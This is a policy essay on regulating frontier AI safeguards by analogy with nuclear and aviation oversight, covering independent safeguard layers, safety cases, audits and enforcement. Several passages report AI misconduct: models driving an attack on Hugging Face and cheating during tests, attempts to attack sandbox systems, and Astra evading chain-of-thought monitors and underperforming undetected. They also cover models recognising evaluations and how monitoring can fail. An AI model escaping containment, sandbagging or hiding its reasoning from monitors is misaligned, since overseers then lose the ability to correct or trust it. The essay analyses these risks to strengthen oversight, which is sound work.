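OpenAI shut down the model that had driven most of the attack and removed the shared service from the affected research systems. It now requires high-risk agents to run in stronger sandboxes with two separate network barriers, one around the sandbox and another in the wider computing system. It is also extending chain-of-thought monitoring to all work in which models use tools. In its report, OpenAI calls for "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls", which is close to the nuclear wording.

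The new response rule is at least as important as the extra barriers. Staff are now called about serious alerts at any hour, and if the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing is therefore the default, whereas on 27 June the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it.

OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and did not restart one large run until 28 August. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The estimate is plausible, but a company that tunes a monitor after an incident already knows what it should have looked for, and the next attack may look different. The repairs made in early July lasted less than two days.

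### When a monitor can see less

Much of OpenAI's new protection depends on reading a model's chain of thought. This worked well for investigating the July incident because the agents often wrote plainly about cheating. Astra is harder to monitor this way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

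OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary text, and noted that most of the worrying results came from tests that told the model to evade its monitors. It also considers Astra better aligned, meaning more likely to respect the limits people set. In a simulation based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did.

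Training and monitoring are supposed to be separate layers, although better training may make up for weaker monitoring. Monitoring is needed most when training has failed without anyone noticing. If a badly trained model is also better at hiding its reasoning, both layers fail together, and good average behaviour does not rule this out.

The same problem affects how developers measure progress. OpenAI reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If the flagging system relies partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from Astra's chain of thought containing less information. The ExploitGym simulation is stronger evidence because it measures what the model tried to do. Even so, OpenAI later revised the system card to caution that seeing no failures does not establish reliability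 in other settings.

Several OpenAI researchers had already described this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile" in a 2025 paper they co-wrote, according to Gizmodo. Fortune (2026) reports that outside experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that lets a model do more of its processing before it writes anything. They worried less about Astra than about rivals taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable. Competitive pressure, which weakens a single company's safety pledge, applies here too, because a developer that gives up an efficient design may lose ground to one that keeps it.

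### What a law could require

A rule requiring a minimum number of layers would be the easiest to write and check, but a developer could meet it without adding much protection. It could count its input classifier and output classifier as two layers even if it had built both from the same model. In the earlier example, adding a sixth safeguard with the same shared cause of failure would leave the combined failure rate at about 1 in 1,000.

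Extra layers also stop more legitimate work. If five independent safeguards each wrongly block 1 per cent of harmless tasks, together they block almost 5 per cent. OpenAI warns that Astra's checks may sometimes interrupt lawful tasks, including defending computers from attack. A rule that only counts layers would cause more legitimate work to be blocked even when the extra layer added little protection.

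A law could require different underlying methods instead. For example, a network barrier that runs ordinary software would still work if a monitor misread the model's reasoning. Methods that look different can still depend on the same thing, as the July isolation failures showed, so the developer would also have to trace which services, credentials and data they share. An unfamiliar method may also have faults that a well-tested one does not, which is the same drawback as fitting two kinds of pump in a reactor.

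Separate teams would protect against a shared mistake or deadline. For example, the team running a hacking test could ask to switch off the classifiers, and a team reporting to a different manager would decide whether the remaining barriers were strong enough. This separation would not help if both teams relied on the same faulty model or service. It is most useful for decisions to weaken a safeguard, where one person's judgement can otherwise affect every layer.

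A ban on single points of failure is the best starting point because it asks what happens when something breaks, however many layers there are. The FAA's rule, which counts failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, is a good model for it. A legislature could adapt it for AI, and add the most useful parts of the other options:

> (1) No single failure, including a mistaken decision, shall be enough for a frontier model to escape its developer's control or give serious help with a catastrophic attack. (2) Safeguards that the developer cannot show to be independent shall count as one safeguard. (3) At least one safeguard against each outcome in (1) shall work even if the model conceals its reasoning and every related model makes the same mistake. (4) Before anyone weakens a safeguard for a test, a separate team shall confirm that the remaining safeguards still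 satisfy (1). (5) If there is a sign that a safeguard has failed, the developer shall pause the affected work until it has found the cause and checked the other safeguards for the same cause.

In July, the shared package service would not have met paragraph 1. Paragraph 4 would have required somebody to check the isolation before the test ran without its usual safeguards, and under paragraph 5 the test would have stopped on 27 June. The clause covers a model's escape as well as the harm that might follow, because a law limited to catastrophic losses might not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, which killed nobody and probably did not cause a billion dollars of damage. Nuclear regulators similarly act on a loss of cooling even if no radiation escapes.

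Proving that safeguards are independent would take work, but a developer can test for independence by collecting 300 attacks that got past one safeguard and trying them on the next. If the next safeguard stopped all 300, the developer could be about 95 per cent confident that this safeguard would miss fewer than 1 per cent of similar attacks. The result would not apply to new kinds of attack, so the developer would also need to study what the safeguards share and repeat the test when the model changes.

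Paragraph 1 cannot remove all single points of failure. A developer may have only one copy of a critical encryption key, or only one executive who can approve a release. A regulator could allow a few named exceptions, as with a reactor's pressure vessel, if the developer takes unusual care over them. Under this clause, a developer could publish a model's weights only if the model would not be dangerous enough to breach paragraph 1 after users removed its safeguards.

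### What the current texts require

The EU Code of Practice calls for safety measures that suit the risk and withstand deliberate attacks. Its examples include filtering training data, inputs and outputs, teaching a model to refuse requests, and releasing it in stages. Signatories choose among these measures, and the Code sets no minimum number of layers and no test of whether the layers fail independently. A regulator could still argue that measures that share an obvious weakness do not withstand attacks.

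The Code's reporting rules could help expose shared causes. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the European AI Office within five days, and their reports must include the root cause and chain of events. If several developers use the same service or safety technique, the office could warn the others before they have the same accident.

California's SB 53 does not require safeguard layers to be independent, but a large developer that promises independent layers in its published framework must provide them. The law also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal model use, usually every three months. This requirement is relevant to the July failure, which happened during internal testing, before any public release. However, a developer could submit its summary on time without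 having checked whether its safeguards share a weakness.

New York's RAISE Act is broadly similar. A developer could satisfy the FRONTIER Act's balance of benefits against risk with one excellent safeguard, or with five weak ones if the verifier wrongly treated them as independent. Congress could prevent that mistake by requiring verifiers to assume that safeguards would fail together unless the developer shows otherwise.

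### Would required layers freeze the technology?

The main objection to fixing the layers in law is that AI safety is too young a field. Reactor designers worked with pumps and valves for decades, but AI developers may replace a safety technique within a year. If a law in 2025 had required developers to monitor every model's chain of thought, a company might have kept paying for that monitor after the chains of thought stopped revealing much, leaving less money for a better one. The law could also have blocked a new design that was safer overall but whose reasoning was harder to read.

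A law can set a goal without naming the technique. The NRC's single-failure test does not specify a brand of pump, and the FAA's rule applies to both hydraulic systems and software. The draft clause takes the same approach. A developer could replace chain-of-thought monitoring with a method that reads the model's internal activity, as long as the new method does not share the other safeguards' weaknesses.

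This reply is mostly right, but it is harder to check whether a developer has met a goal than whether it has installed equipment. An inspector can confirm in an afternoon that a classifier is running, whereas a dispute over whether two classifiers are independent could last for months and need experts the regulator does not have. A regulator could reduce the problem by publishing examples of arrangements it accepts and updating them every year. Developers could follow an example or show that another arrangement works at least as well.

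Readable reasoning may be an exception that deserves a specific rule, at least temporarily. Once the industry adopts designs that hide a model's reasoning, going back could be expensive, and no single company has much reason to wait. A legislature could require developers to keep reasoning as readable as it is now until they show that another monitoring method works, with an expiry date so that the rule does not outlast its purpose. This would slow some designs down, as the objection warns, but the delay is easier to justify here because the rule would protect a safeguard that developers already use and do not yet know how to replace.

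## How a developer shows that its safeguards are good enough

A law that sets a safety goal must also specify who has to prove that a company has met it. The burden of proof determines the outcome when the evidence is unclear, as it does for nuclear upgrades in Britain and America. Evidence about frontier models is usually unclear, so the burden of proof may affect safety more than the wording of the goal.

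### Detailed rules and goals

Under detailed rules, the regulator works out what makes a plant safe, writes it down and sends inspectors to check. The company knows what to buy, and an inspector needs little judgement to see whether a fire door closes. But the people who write the rules have to foresee every danger, and a company that has followed every rule has little reason to look for dangers the rules missed.

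Britain's offshore oil industry worked largely this way until July 1988, when explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen's public inquiry judged such inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use" as a test of how the company managed safety. Since 1992, regulations have required offshore operators to prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry had formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

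With a safety case, the company chooses its own safeguards but must persuade the regulator that they work. The regulator can refuse permission because of a gap in the argument, without proving that the gap would cause an accident. The method needs regulators who understand the technology well enough to find the gaps, and it produces long documents that few people read in full. Most countries therefore mix the two approaches. British nuclear regulators publish detailed guidance on good practice, and American applicants must show that they meet the detailed rules before receiving a licence.

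### A safety case for a cracking reactor

At Hunterston B, a now-closed Scottish nuclear station, each reactor core contained about 3,000 graphite bricks with channels for fuel and control rods. Graphite cracks as it ages. If enough bricks cracked, an earthquake might distort the channels and stop the control rods from entering, so EDF had to show that it could still shut the reactor down. EDF argued roughly as follows.

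| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few enough bricks have cracked | Cracks develop predictably between inspections | Camera inspections of the channels |
| The channels stay usable in a severe earthquake | Bricks with that many cracks can shift only a limited distance | Computer models, checked against a scale model on a shaking table |
| The control rods will enter | The rods can bend around the predicted distortion | Tests of jointed rods in distorted channels |
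| Shutdown does not depend on the rods alone | Nitrogen can also stop the chain reaction | Tests of the nitrogen system |

The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, footage of cracked bricks is evidence about what would happen in an earthquake only if the argument connects the number of cracks to how the channels would move. A reviewer can challenge any link in this reasoning, for example by asking whether the cameras filmed enough channels.

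The safety case allowed 350 cracked bricks. In 2018 EDF estimated that Reactor 3 had about 370, and the reactor stayed shut for more than two years while the company prepared a new case for a higher limit. The regulator then allowed about six months of operation. EDF had to justify the higher limit with further inspections and analysis, and it earned nothing from the reactor in the meantime, although raising a limit after a plant has crossed it does look suspicious.

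### What testing can show

Aircraft certification relies more on detailed rules. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on which rules apply to a new design and how the manufacturer will show compliance with each one, by test, analysis or inspection. In one test, engineers load the wings to 150 per cent of the greatest load they expect in service. A single test is informative because engineers can measure the wing's margin of strength. Showing that a failure is rare takes far more testing.

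Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A developer that wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore needs 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n* and the developer needs about 47,000 trials in total.

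Aviation's target for catastrophic system failures is about one in a billion flight hours. Showing by testing that a system meets this target would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA likewise argued that testing could not establish failure rates this low for critical software.

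Manufacturers therefore combine tests with design analysis. They measure how often individual parts fail, then use the design to work out which combinations of failures would be catastrophic. Software does not wear out, so it has no failure rate of this kind. Regulators instead look at how the company wrote it. DO-178C, an industry standard that the FAA accepts, has 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Among other things, the company must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it.

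Process checks do not measure a failure rate either. Nobody has shown that meeting 71 objectives produces software that fails no more than once in a billion hours. Process checks also cannot correct a bad requirement. Boeing's MCAS software, for example, broadly worked as designed, but the design was flawed. The case for process checks rests mainly on aviation's long record with similar software, and frontier AI has no such record.

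### Why trained models are harder

Developers shape a model's behaviour by choosing data and rewards, not by writing it line by line. Training then adjusts billions of numbers, and a reviewer cannot find the ones that make the model meet a requirement such as refusing to help with a nerve agent. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* doubts that formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets a specification, can cope with such models. A developer can still document its data and rewards, but the link between a careful training process and a safe model is much weaker than the link between a requirement and the few lines of code that implement it.

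The 3/*n* rule also has conditions that are hard to meet when testing a frontier model. The trials must resemble real use, but attackers look for unusual requests that no tester tried. The trials must also be independent, so 30,000 rewordings of one question count for far fewer than 30,000 trials. The testers must notice every failure, and the developer must not change the model afterwards. Long tasks are also hard to test this way, because 30,000 eight-hour runs take 240,000 hours of running time.

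OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model the company had trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. This is a sensible way to learn, as long as the early failures are small.

A popular model may handle more than a billion requests in a day, so within a week of release its developer can collect as much evidence as an aircraft manufacturer would get from an airline fleet over centuries. This is enough to measure common, visible faults very precisely. It helps much less with a failure that nobody notices, or one so serious that it must not happen even once.

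### The first AI safety cases

In October 2024, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, extended the method to frontier developers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, either under their own policies or under regulation. The paper defines "safe enough" as not posing an unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide what risk is acceptable.

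Earlier that year, Joshua Clymer and colleagues had sorted possible safety arguments into four kinds. A developer could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy, or that a credible AI adviser vouches for it. The first argument is the easiest to check but stops working as models improve. OpenAI can hardly argue that Astra is unable to cause a catastrophe by hacking, because it rated Astra's hacking ability "Critical".

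Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases in 2024. It warned that a full version could run to hundreds of pages and that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible. It aimed for an argument that others could check, ideally one that puts an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) catalogues the claims, arguments and evidence used in safety cases. One common argument is comparative, that a new system is no worse than a baseline. This shows that the new system is safe enough only if the baseline was. OpenAI's tests show that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Safety can also decline unnoticed over a series of models if each is allowed to be slightly worse than the one before.

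### Nimrod and the wish to confirm

A developer that writes its own safety case wants to conclude that its safeguards are good enough. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, warn that this can affect the evidence as well as the reasoning. A team that hopes to show a model cannot hack may, without meaning to deceive anyone, choose test tasks that are unlikely to reveal hacking ability.

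The best-known example of such a safety case is the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The most likely cause was escaped fuel touching a very hot air duct. BAE Systems, which supported the aircraft, had drawn up the safety case between 2001 and 2005 with the Ministry of Defence team responsible for the fleet. It was meant to find dangers of this kind.

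*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crash. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, and did not tell the ministry how much was unfinished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading BAE's reports.

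Thirty years of flying was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Even half a million hours without such a fire would show only that the rate was below about 1 in 170,000 per hour. The RAF had added air-to-air refuelling during the Falklands War in 1982, so the hours flown before then were little evidence of how dangerous refuelling was. AI developers change their models far more often, and a good record with an old version can mislead them in the same way.

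Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with shorter "risk cases", which would draw attention to what could go wrong. The Ministry of Defence later rejected the idea, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) instead propose requiring the people who write a safety case to search for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence, and to record how they dealt with each one. Barrett and colleagues apply this approach to AI. One defeater they list is that evaluators may bias their tasks under pressure.

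A search for defeaters can also become a formality. To guard against this, a developer could assign the search to a team that gains nothing from the release and count how often the defeaters it finds change a decision. If the team finds dozens of defeaters across ten consecutive safety cases and none changes a decision, it is probably recording only those that are easy to answer.

### What safety engineers objected to

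By 2026, safety engineers were complaining that AI researchers used the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by researchers in safety engineering and law at the University of York, objects mainly that many AI safety cases begin when the model is already finished. These cases then argue that the model is safe because testers did not find a problem. In aerospace, the paper argues, engineers justify a design through decisions they made during development, and a test such as firing birds at an engine is only one step.

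The York paper proposes that the safety case start before training and continue until the developer retires the model. The developer would keep a log of hazards, decide how to remove or reduce each one, and name a person who accepts any remaining risk. In the paper's worked example, the top claim is that a system does not lead to a catastrophic impact. The argument then covers two hazards, deceptive behaviour and help with weapons of mass destruction, each with evidence from development, deployment and later monitoring.

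The paper also criticises an earlier sketch that placed test results directly under the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. The equivalent at Hunterston would be showing the regulator a film of the bricks without explaining how they would behave in an earthquake.

These criticisms are convincing, but the York method has its own problems. As an example of risk reduction, the paper cites a training technique that cut scheming in tests from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent, and suggests that a developer might accept the remaining risk. At 1 per cent per task, an agent would have a 95 per cent chance of scheming at least once in 300 tasks. The paper also observes that a risk of human extinction seems to have infinite severity, and proposes dealing with this by applying the "as low as reasonably practicable" test. If the harm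 were infinite, no finite cost would be grossly disproportionate to it, so the test would forbid any model with such a risk. A limit on the probability of extinction, set separately from cost, would be more useful.

The York paper discusses a more basic objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that safety cases damage a company's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. The paper replies that a proper safety case involves gathering evidence throughout development. That is how the method should work, but a company can believe it is preparing a safety case without working that way, as BAE Systems did. Greenblatt's concern is still reasonable when everyone who reviews the argument wants the product released.

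### OpenAI's call for safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for "structured safety documentation" before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. It described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes models more complex and harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. Under this proposal, developers would have to show evidence of safety much earlier than in a pre-release review, which would have come too late for the July intrusion.

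OpenAI's guidelines cover much of what went wrong in July. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes reviews of training tasks, penalties for models that exploit a test, and tamper-proof storage for agents' transcripts. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome), reports that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

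A veto for each reviewer is stronger than a majority vote because one doubtful reviewer can stop the work. Tying the safety case to performance reviews could help or harm, since a manager who loses a bonus over an incident has a reason both to prevent it and to describe it as minor. The bonus should depend on whether outsiders later find the safety case honest and complete.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines as far better than current practice, but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worried about listing dangers one by one, which fails when the list is incomplete. He would also count an attempted breach as an incident even if something stopped it. This improvement would be easy to make, and airlines learn a great deal from near misses.

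By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before its release. Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had still called full safety cases an aspiration, so these are presumably early versions.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that the whole industry should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, which its *People must remain in control of the future* presents as a way to keep people in control. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity could help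 show that a model is approaching a threshold, but a regulator would need other evidence that the monitoring works.

In all these arrangements except the last, OpenAI's own people or its foundation decide whether the evidence is good enough. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that a lack of transparency at many AI companies makes it hard for outsiders to verify safety claims or assign liability after an accident. They propose standard safety documentation, but somebody outside the company still has to check it.

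### Compliance audits and adequacy reviews

Illinois's SB 315 uses a compliance audit, in which an outside auditor checks whether a developer did what it was supposed to do. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar audit of every large developer each year. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the developer would publish a redacted report and send it to federal officials and to state attorneys general who ask to take part.

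At very large developers, the bill's licensed verifiers (independent verification organisations) would also judge whether the risk controls are adequate under the bill's balancing standard. They would assess each developer continuously and have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce.

Suppose a framework promises that the developer will test its model with 200 requests for help with a biological weapon before each release, and the model refuses them all. A compliance auditor confirms that the developer made the 200 requests and recorded the answers correctly, so the developer passes. A verifier judging adequacy would apply the 3/*n* rule, by which 200 refusals show only that the failure rate is below about 1.5 per cent. If users might make 10,000 such requests a year, as many as 150 could succeed. The verifier should therefore demand more tests or another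 safeguard.

Compliance audits have advantages over adequacy reviews. Two competent auditors should reach the same answer, and a developer can predict the result. An adequacy review depends on judgement, so verifiers may disagree, and the private firm doing the review gains considerable influence over what its clients may release. But if a developer's framework is weak, a compliance audit can only confirm that the developer followed it.

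Both kinds of check depend on what the assessor can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 is the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. At level 2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends that the most advanced developers reach level 2 soon. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

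An assurance level measures confidence in the auditor's findings, not the safety of the company. An auditor at level 4 could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor. A law therefore needs to specify the question the auditor must answer as well as the assurance level. METR, for example, saw private material about the July intrusion but did not assess the safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold, because a small change to a model or its software can make an audit out of date within days. Such a rule would have helped with the Nimrod. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models or might sell audits, so they would benefit if governments required audits. The levels are still useful whoever does the auditing.

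The White House accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 also includes outside auditors. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord is voluntary, names no auditors and sets no technical standards for what they must test. A company could therefore satisfy it with either a thorough adequacy review or a quick check of a few procedures.

### Who pays the verifier

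Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer hires its own verifier. A verifier with two clients of equal size would lose half its income if one left. It might not approve an obviously dangerous model, but it could settle every uncertain question in its client's favor, and there are many such questions in frontier AI.

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some measurements. Auditors chosen by the factories often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80 per cent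 less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

AI regulators could copy the random assignment and the central fund fairly easily. Checking a verifier's work by repeating it is harder than measuring a chimney a second time and comparing the numbers, because two honest verifiers may disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate. A regulator could at least have a second verifier rerun the tests and look for dangers that the first one missed.

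Random assignment also needs enough verifiers to choose from. The Institute for Security and Technology, in its markup of OpenAI's June blueprint, notes that there are only about five frontier developers and that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing. Public assessors would not depend on fees, but they would have to compete with AI companies for staff and would face political pressure, particularly if the government wanted to use the model.

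An industry-funded testing body would be a middle course. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026, with independent experts holding most seats on the board. AI companies would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release, and passing the body's tests could later become compulsory. A shared body cannot lose a client to a more lenient competitor, which removes the worst incentive. But the companies could still press for a smaller budget or easier tests, so the government should set a fee that they cannot reduce.

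Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a developer. They propose standard contracts to keep companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a separate body to audit the auditors, as one already does for American accounting firms. The FRONTIER Act includes a weaker check, an annual report to Congress on the verifiers' independence. By the time Congress learned of a problem from the report, the verifiers might have approved several models.

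### When a model recognises the test

An honest, well-paid verifier can still be misled if the model behaves differently during testing than in use. In 2015 it emerged that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and switched on full pollution controls, then reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory's measurements were accurate, but they didn't reflect the cars' emissions on the road.

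Volkswagen's engineers programmed that behaviour deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it, because tests often contain artificial names, tidy files and unrealistically easy chances to misbehave. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested how well models could tell tests from real use across 61 datasets. The best model did much better than chance, though not as well as people. Models have become considerably more capable since then.

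A model's ability to recognise tests weakens the evidence only if the model also behaves better when it recognises one. Suppose such a model passes 30,000 tests but recognises 90 per cent of them. Only the other 3,000 reliably show how it behaves in real use, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the results may show only that it can identify the behaviour its developer wants.

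One remedy is to make tests more realistic by building them from real tasks and computer systems. This helps, but models also get better at telling tests from real use, and customers may not want a developer to build tests from their work. Researchers can also look for the patterns inside a model that correspond to recognising a test, then weaken them. When Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests, which suggests that the ordinary results had slightly understated its misbehaviour.

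As a third approach, OpenAI's guidelines recommend that developers track how often a model recognises that it is in a test and set thresholds that block further progress. But if the developer counts how often the model mentions a test in its chain of thought, a training team under pressure could reduce the count by teaching the model not to mention it. The guidelines also advise against letting automated graders see the model's reasoning during training, which removes one way this could happen. A verifier should still use a measure that the training team has never seen.

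Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the Volkswagen problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. An AI developer can similarly compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, starting with limited internal use under close monitoring. A large difference would be strong evidence that the tests are unreliable, but finding no difference would be weaker evidence that they are reliable, because a model might behave well in both settings until an unusual opportunity appeared.

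A developer can also build its safety case on safeguards that would hold even if the model were trying to defeat them. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape their sandboxes, reach the internet and contact other agents. If the models fail, that is evidence that the containment works, and it doesn't assume that the models are well behaved. It does assume that they tried hard, which is uncertain for a model like Astra that can underperform without being detected. A verifier should therefore plant a few known weaknesses in the sandbox. If a model misses weaknesses that it could easily exploit, its failure to get past the real barriers is poor evidence that they are sound.

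## How nuclear and aviation regulators enforce safety duties

A regulator that finds a weak safety case or a skipped inspection needs the power to act. In nuclear power and aviation, that power starts with the company's licence or certificate, which the regulator can attach conditions to, suspend or revoke.

### Turning a broad duty into specific conditions

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to each nuclear site licence. Most set goals, and the licence holder writes its own arrangements for meeting them. Condition 17, which requires the licence holder to give due priority to safety, is among the broadest.

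According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, EDF puts this priority into practice by keeping its safety and assurance director outside the chain of command that runs the reactors. The director also reports to an inspector general in the wider EDF group. Condition 13 requires a nuclear safety committee that includes independent experts. If EDF rejects the committee's advice, it must notify ONR and give its reasons. An inspector can easily check whether EDF sent that notice, but would struggle to prove that a board does not put safety first.

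Regulators seldom enforce a broad priority clause by itself because a breach is hard to prove. Suppose a manager puts off repairing an emergency pump for five days so that the plant can sell electricity during a cold spell. Under a "due priority" clause, the regulator has to show what the manager considered, and that weighing it properly would have led to a different decision. If the licence lets the plant run for only 72 hours without that pump, the regulator can prove the breach from the maintenance log. American reactor licences contain many such limits, called technical specifications. These limits are also fairer to the company, which knows in advance what it has to do.

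Courts enforce a broad duty if it comes with a usable test. In Britain, the gross disproportion test makes the "reasonably practicable" duty enforceable, as when Octel was convicted of breaching it. Duties to give safety "due priority" or "highest priority" have no such test.

The NRC has tried to have its inspectors check directly whether companies put safety first. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining still held in the cooling water. Afterwards the NRC changed its reviews so that inspectors would notice sooner when a company was no longer keeping safety "as the highest priority". But the NRC's policy statement on safety culture sets expectations rather than binding requirements, so the agency still needs a specific violation before it can fine anyone.

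### Resident inspectors and graded responses

The NRC bases at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant. They have offices on site and can walk into the control room at any time. A resident can spot a pattern of small faults that a visiting team would miss. Residents may also become too friendly with the staff, so the NRC limits how many years an inspector spends at one plant. ONR's inspectors visit their sites regularly but are not based there.

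The NRC grades inspection findings by colour. Where it can calculate the risk, the colour depends on how much the fault raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. A finding is green if the increase is below about 1 in a million, white from that level, yellow from 1 in 100,000 and red from 1 in 10,000.

Suppose a plant's yearly chance of core damage is 1 in 50,000 with a certain pump working and 1 in 2,000 without it. If the pump is broken for a tenth of a year, the added risk is

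(1/2,000 − 1/50,000) × 0.1 ≈ 1 in 21,000,

which is yellow. If staff find and repair the fault within a day, the added risk is about 1 in 760,000, which is white. The company therefore has a reason to find faults quickly.

The NRC places each plant in one of five main columns based on the colours and the performance data that the plant submits every quarter. The NRC manual from May 2026 sets out what happens in each column.

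| Column | Usual trigger | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Green results only | Routine inspections |
| 2 | White results | An extra inspection of the causes |
| 3 | One yellow result | A broader inspection, and sometimes a request for an independent assessment of safety culture |
| 4 | One red or several yellow results | A much larger inspection, written commitments from the company, and possibly a shutdown order |
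| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the company can or will protect the public | A shutdown order |

A plant can stay in column 1 despite a white fault if the company identifies the fault itself, which rewards companies for looking for problems. A plant in column 4 stays there until the NRC has checked that the company kept its commitments, even if no findings remain open.

Fixed responses also make it harder for the regulator to do nothing. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the NRC, credits the system with this advantage in *Reactor Oversight Process*. Under the previous system, the NRC rated each plant about once every two years, and the Dresden plant in Illinois spent nearly eight of that system's last ten years on a watch list.

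In March 2026, the NRC announced an estimated 38 per cent cut in routine inspection hours as part of the wider nuclear reforms (NRC, 2026). NRC staff called it the most substantial change since the current system began in 2000. One major engineering inspection now happens every three years instead of every year, according to the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*.

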